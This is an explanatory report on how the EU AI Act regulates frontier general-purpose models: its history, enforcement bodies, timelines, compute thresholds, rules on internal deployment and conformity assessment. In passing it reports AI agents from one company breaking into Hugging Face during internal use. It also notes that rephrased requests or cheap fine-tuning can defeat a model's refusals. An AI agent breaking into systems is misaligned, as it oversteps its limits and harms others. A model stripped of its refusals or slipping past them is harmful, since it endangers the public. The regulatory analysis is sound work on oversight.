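# The EU AI Act's rules for frontier AI models, and whether they can verify that a model is safe

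## The Act, the institutions and the dates

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since 1 August 2024 and applies directly in all 27 member states. Most of it concerns AI systems, which are working products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A shorter part, Chapter V, concerns general-purpose AI models, which are large trained models that can do a wide range of tasks and support many different products. Under Chapter V, every company that provides such a model must document it. Providers of the most capable models, formally "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models for short), must also test for large-scale dangers and reduce them.

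Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce those duties. A supervisor there who has to judge a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence, must apply a law first written for ordinary products. This causes several of the supervisor's difficulties.

### From product safety to general-purpose models

When the Commission began its work on AI policy in 2018, it did not plan to propose a new law. According to the legal scholar Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, it changed course because an expert group pointed out gaps in existing law, civil society organisations demanded binding duties, and some companies wanted legal certainty. The Commission published a White Paper in February 2020 and a full proposal on 21 April 2021.

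The proposal borrowed heavily from EU product-safety law. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) traced much of the proposal's wording to a 2008 decision that was already the template for a wide range of product rules. The main enforcement bodies, national market surveillance authorities, also came from product-safety law. Smuha still describes the final text as "product safety legislation at heart".

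The Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. It bans a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It allows high-risk uses if the provider manages risks, controls the quality of its data, keeps technical documentation and logs, arranges human oversight and makes the system accurate, robust and secure. Before sale, the provider must show that a high-risk system meets these requirements through a procedure called a conformity assessment. Some other systems, such as chatbots, carry duties to inform users, and the rest face no new requirements. Much of this sorting depends on the system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

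A general-purpose model has no intended purpose in that sense. The same model can draft a contract, screen a CV and explain virology. *The European Union AI Act* (2024), from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, identifies this as the problem, because product-safety rules work when a product has a single purpose whose risks can be assessed. The 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had noticed a version of this gap in the draft's ban on manipulative systems, which a vendor might avoid by selling a general-purpose system for the buyer to reconfigure. But according to Smuha, legislators added duties for the models themselves only when the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 pushed them to.

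The European Parliament and three national governments fought over those duties in the autumn of 2023. The Parliament wanted binding rules for "foundation models", the usual term at the time. On 10 November, Germany, France and Italy came out strongly against the Parliament's approach, and the future of the whole Act became uncertain, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming*. In a joint paper, summarised in Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and argued that the risks lie in the application of AI systems, not in the technology.

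Their argument has some force. A model doesn't reject job applications until someone builds it into a hiring tool, and the firm that builds the tool knows much more than the model's developer about how employers will use it. The argument is much weaker for dangers that come from the model's own abilities. If a model can guide a novice through the production of a pathogen, every product built on it may have the same ability, and a small firm that rents the model is poorly placed to discover the ability or train it away.

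The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on two tiers, with stricter rules for "high-impact" models. The final round of talks began on 6 December 2023. The negotiators had dealt with models within the first 22 hours, and the Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news service. The provisional deal on the whole Act followed on 9 December. The codes-of-conduct idea partly survived, since providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

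*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) fairly describes the outcome as a "parallel governance track". The rules for models stand beside the product-safety rules, with their own duties, supervisor and powers of investigation. Whether the addition was a success is debatable. An essay in Tech Policy Press, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, argues that the legislature adapted its text in the middle of a negotiation, and disputes critics' claim that ChatGPT had exposed the law as obsolete. Even that essay leaves open whether the adaptation was enough, because that depends on how the Commission uses its tools.

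### A model, and a hiring tool built on it

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems, and this distinction determines who has which duties. *Recital 97* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), one of the numbered paragraphs of reasoning that precede the Act's articles, explains that a model is an essential component of an AI system but is not a system on its own. It becomes one when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

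Suppose that company A trains a frontier model and sells access to it through an API, which lets other firms' software send requests to the model. Company B uses that access to build a hiring tool, which uses the model to score CVs against a job description and shows a recruiter a ranked list. The tool is an AI system, made up of A's model plus B's instructions, database and user interface. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of high-risk use, so B's tool falls under the high-risk requirements, while A has the duties of a model provider.

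Neither company's compliance substitutes for the other's. A's file should describe what the model can do in general, including capabilities that recruiters would never use. B's file has to cover the specific tool, including whether its rankings are accurate and whether they disadvantage some group of applicants. A supervisor could find that B's tool meets every requirement and still learn almost nothing about whether A's model can help with a cyberattack.

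If A puts its own model into its own chatbot and offers the chatbot in the EU, A holds both roles. Under recital 97, the model counts as placed on the market, and the duties for models apply in addition to those for systems. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence, need no separate category. The European Commission explains in its guidance on the Act that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and will also be an AI system, because it usually has some form of interface.

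Two legal terms in this example need exact definitions, which are in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text:

- A *provider* is a company, person or public body that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. It makes no difference whether the provider charges money or where in the world it is based.
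- *Placing on the market* is the first time that anyone makes the model or system available in the EU, that is, supplies it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity.

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the provider places it on the market. The provider must comply once it releases the model.

### Who supervises what

Marcelin (2026) calls the enforcement model "hybrid" in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the rules for AI systems.

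The AI Office, which does this work, is part of the Commission rather than a separate agency. Under the Act's definitions, every reference to the AI Office is to be read as a reference to the Commission. The Commission as an institution therefore holds the powers over a frontier model and is responsible for using them.

The AI Board brings together one representative from each member state. Under *Article 65* of the Act, the AI Office attends the Board's meetings without a vote and runs its secretariat. The Board advises and coordinates but has no power to investigate a model.

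The Scientific Panel is a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks. The Commission selects its members, and national authorities can also ask for their help. The panel has 60 members and had recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

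Each member state must name at least two kinds of national authority. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems after they reach the market, and can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. A notifying authority authorises independent organisations, which are then called notified bodies, to carry out conformity assessments before systems are sold. It does not assess systems itself. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and a single point of contact. Marcelin found that in March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 member states.

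In the hiring example, if B is an independent company, its national market surveillance authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises A's model. If A or a sister company in the same group builds the tool, the AI Office generally supervises both the tool and the model. That last rule comes from the Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). There are exceptions, notably where a sector already has its own supervisor.

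### The dates

The Act's parts apply at different times, and the Omnibus moved several of the dates. *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the amended schedule, and the Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the earlier steps.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach a provisional deal |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
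| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on AI practices apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models apply to newly released models |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties for models |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements apply to stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools |
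| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements apply to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices |

For one year, the providers of new models had legal duties that nobody could enforce. The duties are in Chapter V, which applied from August 2025. The Commission's powers of investigation are in a different chapter, which applied from the Act's general start date a year later, as did the article on fines for model providers. During that year, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. The firm says the Office still prefers to start with these dialogues, and that they may intensify now that the Office has formal powers.

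Because older models get extra time to comply, a supervisor must first establish when a model was released. A model that first reached the EU market in July 2025 has until August 2027, while one that arrived a month later has had to comply from its first day on the market. This exemption matters less with each new generation of frontier models.

The EU postponed the dates for high-risk systems because the technical standards that providers were supposed to follow were late, and so were many of the national authorities. The recitals in the Official Journal cite both delays, along with the risk of a significant rise in costs. In the example above, the duties for A's model have been enforceable since August 2026, but the high-risk requirements for B's hiring tool, which would have started on the same day, now begin sixteen months later.

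### What a check can establish

Suppose that A writes in its file for the AI Office, "this model gives no serious help with making a pathogen." The large-scale harms that the European Commission associates with the most advanced models include biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. A supervisor checking A's sentence might want to establish that A followed a procedure, that A's statements are true, or that the model is safe. Evidence that settles one of these questions may not settle the others.

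Procedure is the easiest to check. From dated plans, test logs and minutes of meetings, an inspector can establish whether A decided what would count as "serious help" before it tested the model, whether it ran the tests it had planned and finished them before release, and whether someone with the authority to stop the release read the results. Most of this requires no knowledge of biology, but the records might be in perfect order even if the tests were poor.

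The supervisor needs evidence beyond the file to check whether A's statements are true, because a file can be complete and well organised but still false. Suppose A reports an experiment in which forty people without laboratory training used the model to plan work with a virus, and did no better than forty others who had only a search engine. The supervisor would want the transcripts, the scoring sheets, proof that the volunteers used the version of the model that A is selling, and ideally a repeat of the experiment by somebody A does not pay.

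A company can breach procedure or make a false statement without its model being dangerous. A company with no test plan may be selling a model too weak to help anyone with biology. Another may misreport the number of volunteers in an experiment but still draw the right conclusion. In both cases the supervisor has good grounds to act against the company but has learned little about the model.

A claim that the model is safe covers what it will do for all its users, including patient and skilled ones, for as long as it is available. A's report on the experiment could therefore be entirely true and the model still unsafe. The volunteers may have been bad at getting useful answers out of it, or the experiment may have left out the one step where its help matters most. A user may also later find a way of phrasing requests that gets past its refusals. One transcript in which the model supplies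 a crucial missing step can refute A's sentence, but harmless transcripts, even a thousand of them, support it only to the extent that the tests resemble what a real attacker would try.

Even a supervisor with excellent tests would have to decide how much risk is acceptable. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but its list of definitions does not include "safe". If the tests suggested that A's model slightly raises a very small chance of a very large disaster, the supervisor could not determine from the tests alone whether A may go on selling it.

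## Deciding whether a model is covered

Chapter V applies to company A only if its model is a general-purpose AI model, and the stricter duties apply only if it is also a systemic-risk model. Whether a model meets these conditions is usually easy to decide for a frontier model on public sale, but much harder for a specialised scientific model or one that A has never released.

### What makes a model general-purpose

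Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model by its abilities. The model must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for use in many different products. The definition contains no number or list of tasks. The Commission thought a precise list would be unworkable, so it used size as a stand-in.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one calculation, such as a multiplication, and the total used to train a model is its training compute. The consultation draft had proposed a threshold of 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of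 the two versions, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The Commission said it raised the threshold because several of the models behind the lower figure came from universities and research non-profits and were not typical of the models the Act should cover.

The figure is only an indication. If A uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model that only transcribes speech, the model exceeds the figure but is not general-purpose. A model below the figure is still general-purpose if it turns out to be broadly capable. The guidelines do not bind companies, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

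### The threshold for systemic risk

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is a systemic-risk model if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since that is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

Suppose that A's model has 400 billion active parameters and that A trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. A common approximation for language models is that training compute equals 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training program works out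 how to adjust it. For A's model:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 3.6 times the threshold. The Commission gives the formula for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. For those, it makes sense to count only the active parameters, because counting all of them would overstate the computation.

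A could also estimate its training compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. If 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, ran for 53 days at 40% of that peak, the result would again be about 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

Under Recital 111, the compute total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model, as well as the first long training run. If a developer has a model write 100 solutions to a problem and trains on the best 10, the European Commission expects the developer to count the compute for all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Under the Commission's approach, the compute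 used to generate the attempts and to update the model's parameters should both count.

This can decide a borderline case. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. Suppose its developer then has it generate 5 trillion tokens of attempts, at two operations per parameter per token, and trains it on 1 trillion of them. The attempts add 1 × 10^24 and the training adds 0.6 × 10^24, which brings the total to 1.06 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

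When counting compute, providers can leave out what they use for testing, for experiments that only inform their staff, and for separate reward models that score a model's attempts. They can also leave out the training of a "parent" model in distillation, where a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. This last exclusion is a serious weakness. A rival that distilled A's model would count its own training and the compute used to generate the outputs, but not the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP that went into A's model. The rival's model could have much of the ability of A's and still fall well below the threshold.

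### Who does the calculation

Company A calculates the figure itself. It may use any method that, in its best judgement, gives a result accurate to within 30%, and it must document its assumptions. The margin makes no difference at 3.6 × 10^25, but it can matter near the threshold of 10^25, where a company could report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25.

People outside the company can rarely repeat the calculation. A may keep secret the number of parameters and tokens, the number of chips, and how long the chips ran. If A publishes the model's weights (its trained parameters), outsiders can count them but can't tell how many tokens A used. A supervisor who obtained A's records could compare the two methods, and could ask A to explain if the chip logs implied twice as much compute as the formula. The comparison would still depend on records that A itself produced.

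In November 2026, three civil society organisations complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The problem is more urgent for companies close to the threshold, which have a reason to come out just below it and whose models get less attention. The leading laboratories' newest models are so large that nobody seriously disputes their status.

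### Notification and rebuttal

A must notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after its model passes the threshold or A learns that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity long before they train a large model, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. If A's plan adds up to 3.6 × 10^25, the two weeks start before the model exists. In the notification, A gives the estimate to two significant figures and describes how it was calculated.

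A can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. A has the burden of proof and would normally have to show, using actual or forecast benchmark results, that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe because, in its view, a model with good safeguards still poses risks that the provider has to keep managing. A's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument and end if the Commission accepts it. A must notify the Commission again if the facts later change substantially or if the information it gave turns out to have been misleading.

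The possibility of rebuttal matters more each year, because the threshold is fixed while frontier models are trained with more and more compute. The Omnibus left the 10^25 figure unchanged, and it still appears in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's own copy of the text as amended to 27 July 2026. The Commission could change the number through a delegated act, without new legislation, and Article 51 requires it to do so when technical progress makes this necessary. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pressed for a higher figure to spare local companies. By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold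 a looming test*.

A higher threshold would spare the AI Office from reading files on models that are no longer near the frontier. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a higher threshold would also leave more capable models uncovered. No single threshold solves both problems. Keeping the threshold at 10^25 and letting developers of weaker models argue for an exemption seems the safer choice, if the AI Office has enough staff to judge their arguments.

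### Designation, and the case of ESM3

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It must conclude, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria include test results, the number of users and the tools the model can reach, according to the European Commission's Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. The stricter duties apply as soon as the provider learns of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. If a provider fails to notify the Commission about a model when required, the Commission can still designate the model and may fine the provider.

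Under Article 51, designation can cover models that the compute threshold misses, but only if they are already general-purpose. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale that this condition appears to exclude. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest, which makes it useful for designing new proteins. It comes in three sizes, with 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download a version of the smallest, while the larger two are available only through an API with safety filters.

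The obstacle to covering ESM3 is the Commission's requirement that a general-purpose model generate language or produce images or video from text. ESM3 produces protein sequences and structures, and the guidelines list models of "physical systems" among those normally out of scope. Qureshi and colleagues point out that the Act itself is less clear. Recital 98 treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general, and ESM3 has more than a billion parameters. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output, which suggests that legislators had such models in mind. Qureshi and colleagues still conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

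The training compute that Qureshi and colleagues give for the smallest version looks wrong. They put it at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times the Commission's 10^23 criterion, on 771 billion tokens. But one pass over that data with 1.4 billion parameters takes only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP (6 × 1.4 billion × 771 billion), so reaching their figure would take some 165 passes. The 98-billion-parameter version would reach it in fewer than three, so the figure very probably belongs to that version. If so, the smallest version, which anyone can download and which worries Qureshi and colleagues most, probably fails the compute criterion as well as the language criterion.

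It is uncertain how dangerous ESM3 is. Qureshi and colleagues judge that it could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, including design and weaponisation, but they describe these ratings as subjective and have not tested them. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. Their legal point does not depend on the answer. Even if tests showed that a protein model seriously helped attackers, the supervisor could not designate it without first arguing that it is general-purpose.

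Training compute and generality, meaning how many things a model can do, are sensible criteria for picking out large language models, but they can miss a small, specialised model that is very good at one dangerous task. Qureshi and colleagues would like the Commission to designate ESM3 under a broader reading of "generality" and to drop or loosen the language criterion in its guidelines. The broader reading could also bring in many scientific models that pose no such danger. Qureshi and colleagues also discuss using other laws, such as export controls, and amending the Act so that designation no longer depends on generality, which would be more robust but slower.

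### When another company modifies the model

If company A continues training its own model, the European Commission treats the result as the same model, and A's duties continue. If another company does the training, the Commission considers that company the provider of a new model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original training compute as an indication of such a change.

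A third of the compute used to train A's model is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train it on another 5 trillion tokens. If Company B, which makes the hiring tool, fine-tuned the model on a million CVs of a thousand tokens each, it would use 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, one five-thousandth of that amount. If B does not know how much compute A used and cannot estimate it, the limit becomes a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or a third of 10^23 FLOP for an original model without systemic risk.

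A company that passes the limit has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the new one is too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the full duties to assess and reduce risk.

The Commission admits that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's training compute. The rule protects small firms that adapt models for ordinary purposes, but compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes the risk. Someone who has the weights can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests with a tiny fraction of the original compute. They could in principle still count as a provider, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test includes systemic risk. But the supervisor would first have to find out about the modification, and a company that considers itself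 below the limit doesn't have to report it.

### Open models, older models and research

Providers of open-source models do not have to write the technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those based outside the EU do not need a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify for these exemptions, a provider has to publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, charge nothing, and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires very large companies to ask for permission.

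The provider of a systemic-risk model must meet the full set of duties even if it releases the model openly. The European Commission notes that users can remove safeguards more easily from an open model, so its provider may have to address the risks before release.

The extra time for models that were already on the EU market in July 2025 may also cover later versions of them. The European Commission applies it to a model's entire lifecycle and treats everything the provider later builds on the same large training run as the same model. A provider could therefore argue that a much-improved version from 2026 counts as an old model if it was built on the training run behind a product released in July 2025. A supervisor would need the provider's training records to check this, because a product's name and release date show little about which run it came from.

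The Act also has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8), in Osborne Clarke's copy of the text, excludes research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. When the European Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, it said that companies and others had asked how these exemptions work in practice, and it promised guidance as a priority.

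### Models that only the developer uses

AI companies often use a new model themselves before they sell it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Before its release, a model may be writing the company's code or helping to train its successor.

If the company intends to release the model, some duties clearly start before release, despite Article 2(8). The company must notify the Commission when it knows the model will pass the threshold, and Article 55 requires it to assess risks from the model's development as well as its use. The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large training run and that risk assessment must continue throughout. Companies that sign the Code of Practice also commit to assessing risks along the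 entire lifecycle, and to continuing to develop or use a model only if they find the risks acceptable.

These duties are consistent with the exemption if they depend on the model eventually being released. Once A sells the model, the supervisor can ask what A did during training. It is much less clear what the supervisor can do if the model causes harm during testing and A has not yet released it, or never does. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was one such unclear case, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

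Now suppose that A never intends to sell the model and uses it only to write software and run experiments. The argument that the Act does not apply starts with the wording of Article 2(1). The Act covers AI systems when a provider places them on the market or puts them into service, which includes the provider's own use, but it covers general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market. Article 3(63) also supports this argument, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

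Pistillo sets out two ways around this. One is to read "placing on the market" broadly, since its definition includes supply for use in a commercial activity, such as a company's own business. He has doubts about this reading because it would leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

His better argument relies on recital 97. Under that recital, A's model counts as placed on the market when A offers its own chatbot, and also when A only puts a system built on the model into service. A model that A's engineers use for serious work will nearly always be part of such a system, for example a coding agent with access to A's files and servers. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly apply to internal systems built on weak, narrow models but not to those built on the most capable ones.

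Recital 97 has an exception for models that a company uses only internally, if that use is not essential to providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights. The European Commission considers that this exception does not cover systemic-risk models. Its later guidelines are more cautious. Their examples of placing a model on the market include internal use that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A company whose staff rely on an unreleased model to build its public chatbot might already meet that description.

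A could still claim the research exemption in Article 2(6). Pistillo thinks it is narrow, because it covers only what a company has developed specifically and solely for scientific research. The Act separates this from "product-oriented" research, and to tell the two apart he borrows a test from EU chemicals law based on the scale and purpose of the work. Under this test, a small model that researchers train to study how deception arises would count as scientific research, but a frontier model that helps to build the next commercial model would not. The analogy is reasonable, but the Court does not have to accept it, and scientific research has a broader meaning in EU data protection law, where it includes technological development and privately funded work.

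The argument for applying the Act seems stronger when A's staff in the EU use a systemic-risk model through an internal tool. It is much weaker if all the use is in California, because the definition of putting into service refers to own use "in the Union", and the argument from recital 97 depends on the model being put into service. The Act does cover foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU, and Pistillo suggests that this could include research results that a company shares with its European staff. But that provision refers to systems, not models. No court has yet ruled on any of these questions.

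Even after a favourable ruling, the supervisor would have trouble learning about models used only inside a company. When a model is on sale, users, researchers, journalists and competitors may notice something wrong with it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal models produce no such signals, so regulators cannot independently find out which ones exist or what they can do. The Code requires a detailed Model Report when a signatory places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper found that the main document for internal models is the company's general safety framework, which describes its procedures at a high level. A supervisor could read that framework without learning that a particular model exists.

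## What conformity assessment checks, and why frontier models do not go through it

Nobody certifies a frontier model before its release, because Article 43, the Act's rule on conformity assessment, applies to high-risk AI systems and not to general-purpose models. A pacemaker or a passenger lift, by contrast, would have a certificate from an independent body.

Articles 53 and 55, which Osborne Clarke reproduces in their current form, set out the duties of model providers. A must document its model, evaluate it and reduce its systemic risks, but no one else has to approve the result. If A is based outside the EU, it must appoint a representative there, which is the closest thing to an outside check. The representative must verify that A has drawn up the documentation and fulfilled its duties, and must resign and inform the AI Office if it believes that A is breaking the rules. But A picks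 the representative, and the Act does not require the representative to test the model.

High-risk products built on A's model do go through conformity assessment. The Act has two procedures, and only one involves anyone outside the company.

### Internal control

In the procedure called internal control, set out in Annex VI, the provider assesses itself. Company B's hiring tool falls under this procedure. B has to do three things:

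1. Verify that its quality management system meets Article 17. This system is the set of written procedures by which B designs, tests and monitors its products, manages data and assigns responsibility.
2. Examine the tool's technical documentation and judge whether the tool meets the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight.
3. Verify that the way it developed the tool, and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale, match the documentation.

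B then signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking sole responsibility for the statement that the tool complies. It adds the CE marking, which also appears on toys and phone chargers, and registers the tool in an EU database. It can then start selling. B must keep the declaration for ten years and show it to the authorities on request. Nobody outside B has to read the technical documentation before recruiters start using the tool.

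Article 6(3) lets some providers avoid even this. A provider whose system falls in one of the Act's high-risk areas can conclude that the system poses no significant risk. It must then document its reasons and register the system, though the Omnibus has reduced the information it must register. B cannot use this exception, because the Act always treats a system in these areas as high-risk if it profiles people, and ranking job applicants is profiling.

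### Assessment by a notified body

Under Annex VII, an independent notified body does the assessment. The provider normally chooses the body, but must declare in writing that it has not made the same application to any other, so it can't apply to several at once and keep the most favourable decision.

The notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and examines the technical documentation for the particular AI system. According to Osborne Clarke's text of the annex, it can go well beyond the documents:

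- Under point 4.3, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where this is relevant and necessary for its task, if appropriate through a remote connection.
- Under point 4.4, it can require more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.
- Under point 4.5, it can get access to the models behind the system, including their parameters where these are relevant.

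The last of these comes with several conditions. The access must be necessary to assess conformity, the notified body must give reasons, and it must first have exhausted "all other reasonable means to verify conformity" and found them insufficient. EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies. A provider could argue for months about whether a less demanding test would have been enough. But the notified body has a strong position because it can refuse the certificate, and the provider cannot sell the system without one.

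If the training data fall short of the Act's requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. If the requirements are met, the notified body issues a certificate for up to four years, or five for AI in regulated products. It must also carry out periodic audits, and the provider has to give it access to the premises where staff design and test the system. The provider has to report any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change requires a new assessment.

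A provider must resolve a notified body's doubts about a system before putting it on the market, but A can release its model even if the AI Office has doubts about it, and can keep selling it until the Commission acts. The Commission can demand access to a model under Article 92, but it has no duty to do so before a release.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

Annex III lists eight areas in which stand-alone AI systems can be high-risk. Providers in seven of them, including recruitment, always use internal control. Only providers in the eighth, biometrics, may need a notified body. That area covers systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by physical features or infer their emotions.

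| What the provider wants to sell | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| A system for hiring, education, credit scoring or another non-biometric use in Annex III | The provider |
| A biometric system that fully applies harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| A biometric system that does not | A notified body |
| AI in a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift | Whoever assesses the product under its own safety law |
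| A general-purpose model, with or without systemic risk | Nobody |

If a biometric system is for use by police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions, a market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, confirms that adding AI to a regulated product does not by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body. If the product's own law lets manufacturers assess their own products when they follow harmonised standards, they can still do so, provided they also follow standards that cover all the high-risk AI requirements. The Omnibus also removed machinery from this arrangement, and the Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the separate law on machines, to apply by August 2028.

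The Omnibus added a list of codes that specify which technologies a notified body is competent to assess. One code covers generative AI systems, including those built on general-purpose models, and another covers emerging technologies such as agents. So a notified body may well have to assess a product with a frontier model inside it, but no code covers a model on its own, because every code refers to AI systems.

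The Commission can extend Annex VII to hiring tools and the other non-biometric uses by a delegated act, without new legislation. Article 43(6) requires it to consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. This power covers only high-risk systems, so the Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to bring in general-purpose models.

### Why the procedure does not fit models

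Conformity assessment compares a product with requirements fixed in advance. B must document how accurately its tool ranks applicants, how the tool could foreseeably fail at that task, and what oversight it needs from a recruiter. An assessor could not evaluate A's model this way because the model has no single intended purpose.

Chapter V also contains few criteria that an assessor could certify a model against. Article 55 requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it does not set a level of risk above which the provider may not sell the model. A notified body could confirm that the provider ran and documented its evaluations, but it would have to set its own limit on risk to certify that the model is acceptably safe.

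The case for a check before release is strongest when the provider publishes the model's weights. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model that runs on the company's own computers, but it can't retrieve files that thousands of people have downloaded, so a mistake found a month after release may be impossible to correct. This is a good argument for having outsiders test the model first, but a weaker one for a certificate that lasts several years, since people may discover new ways to use or modify the model within weeks.

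### Harmonised standards

The high-risk requirements are broad. For example, a system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure. Technical standards are meant to supply the detail. If the Commission cites a European standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity. Authorities then assume that the provider meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

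CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, write these standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Act, the Commission reviews the content of each finished standard and submits it for citation only if it accurately reflects the law.

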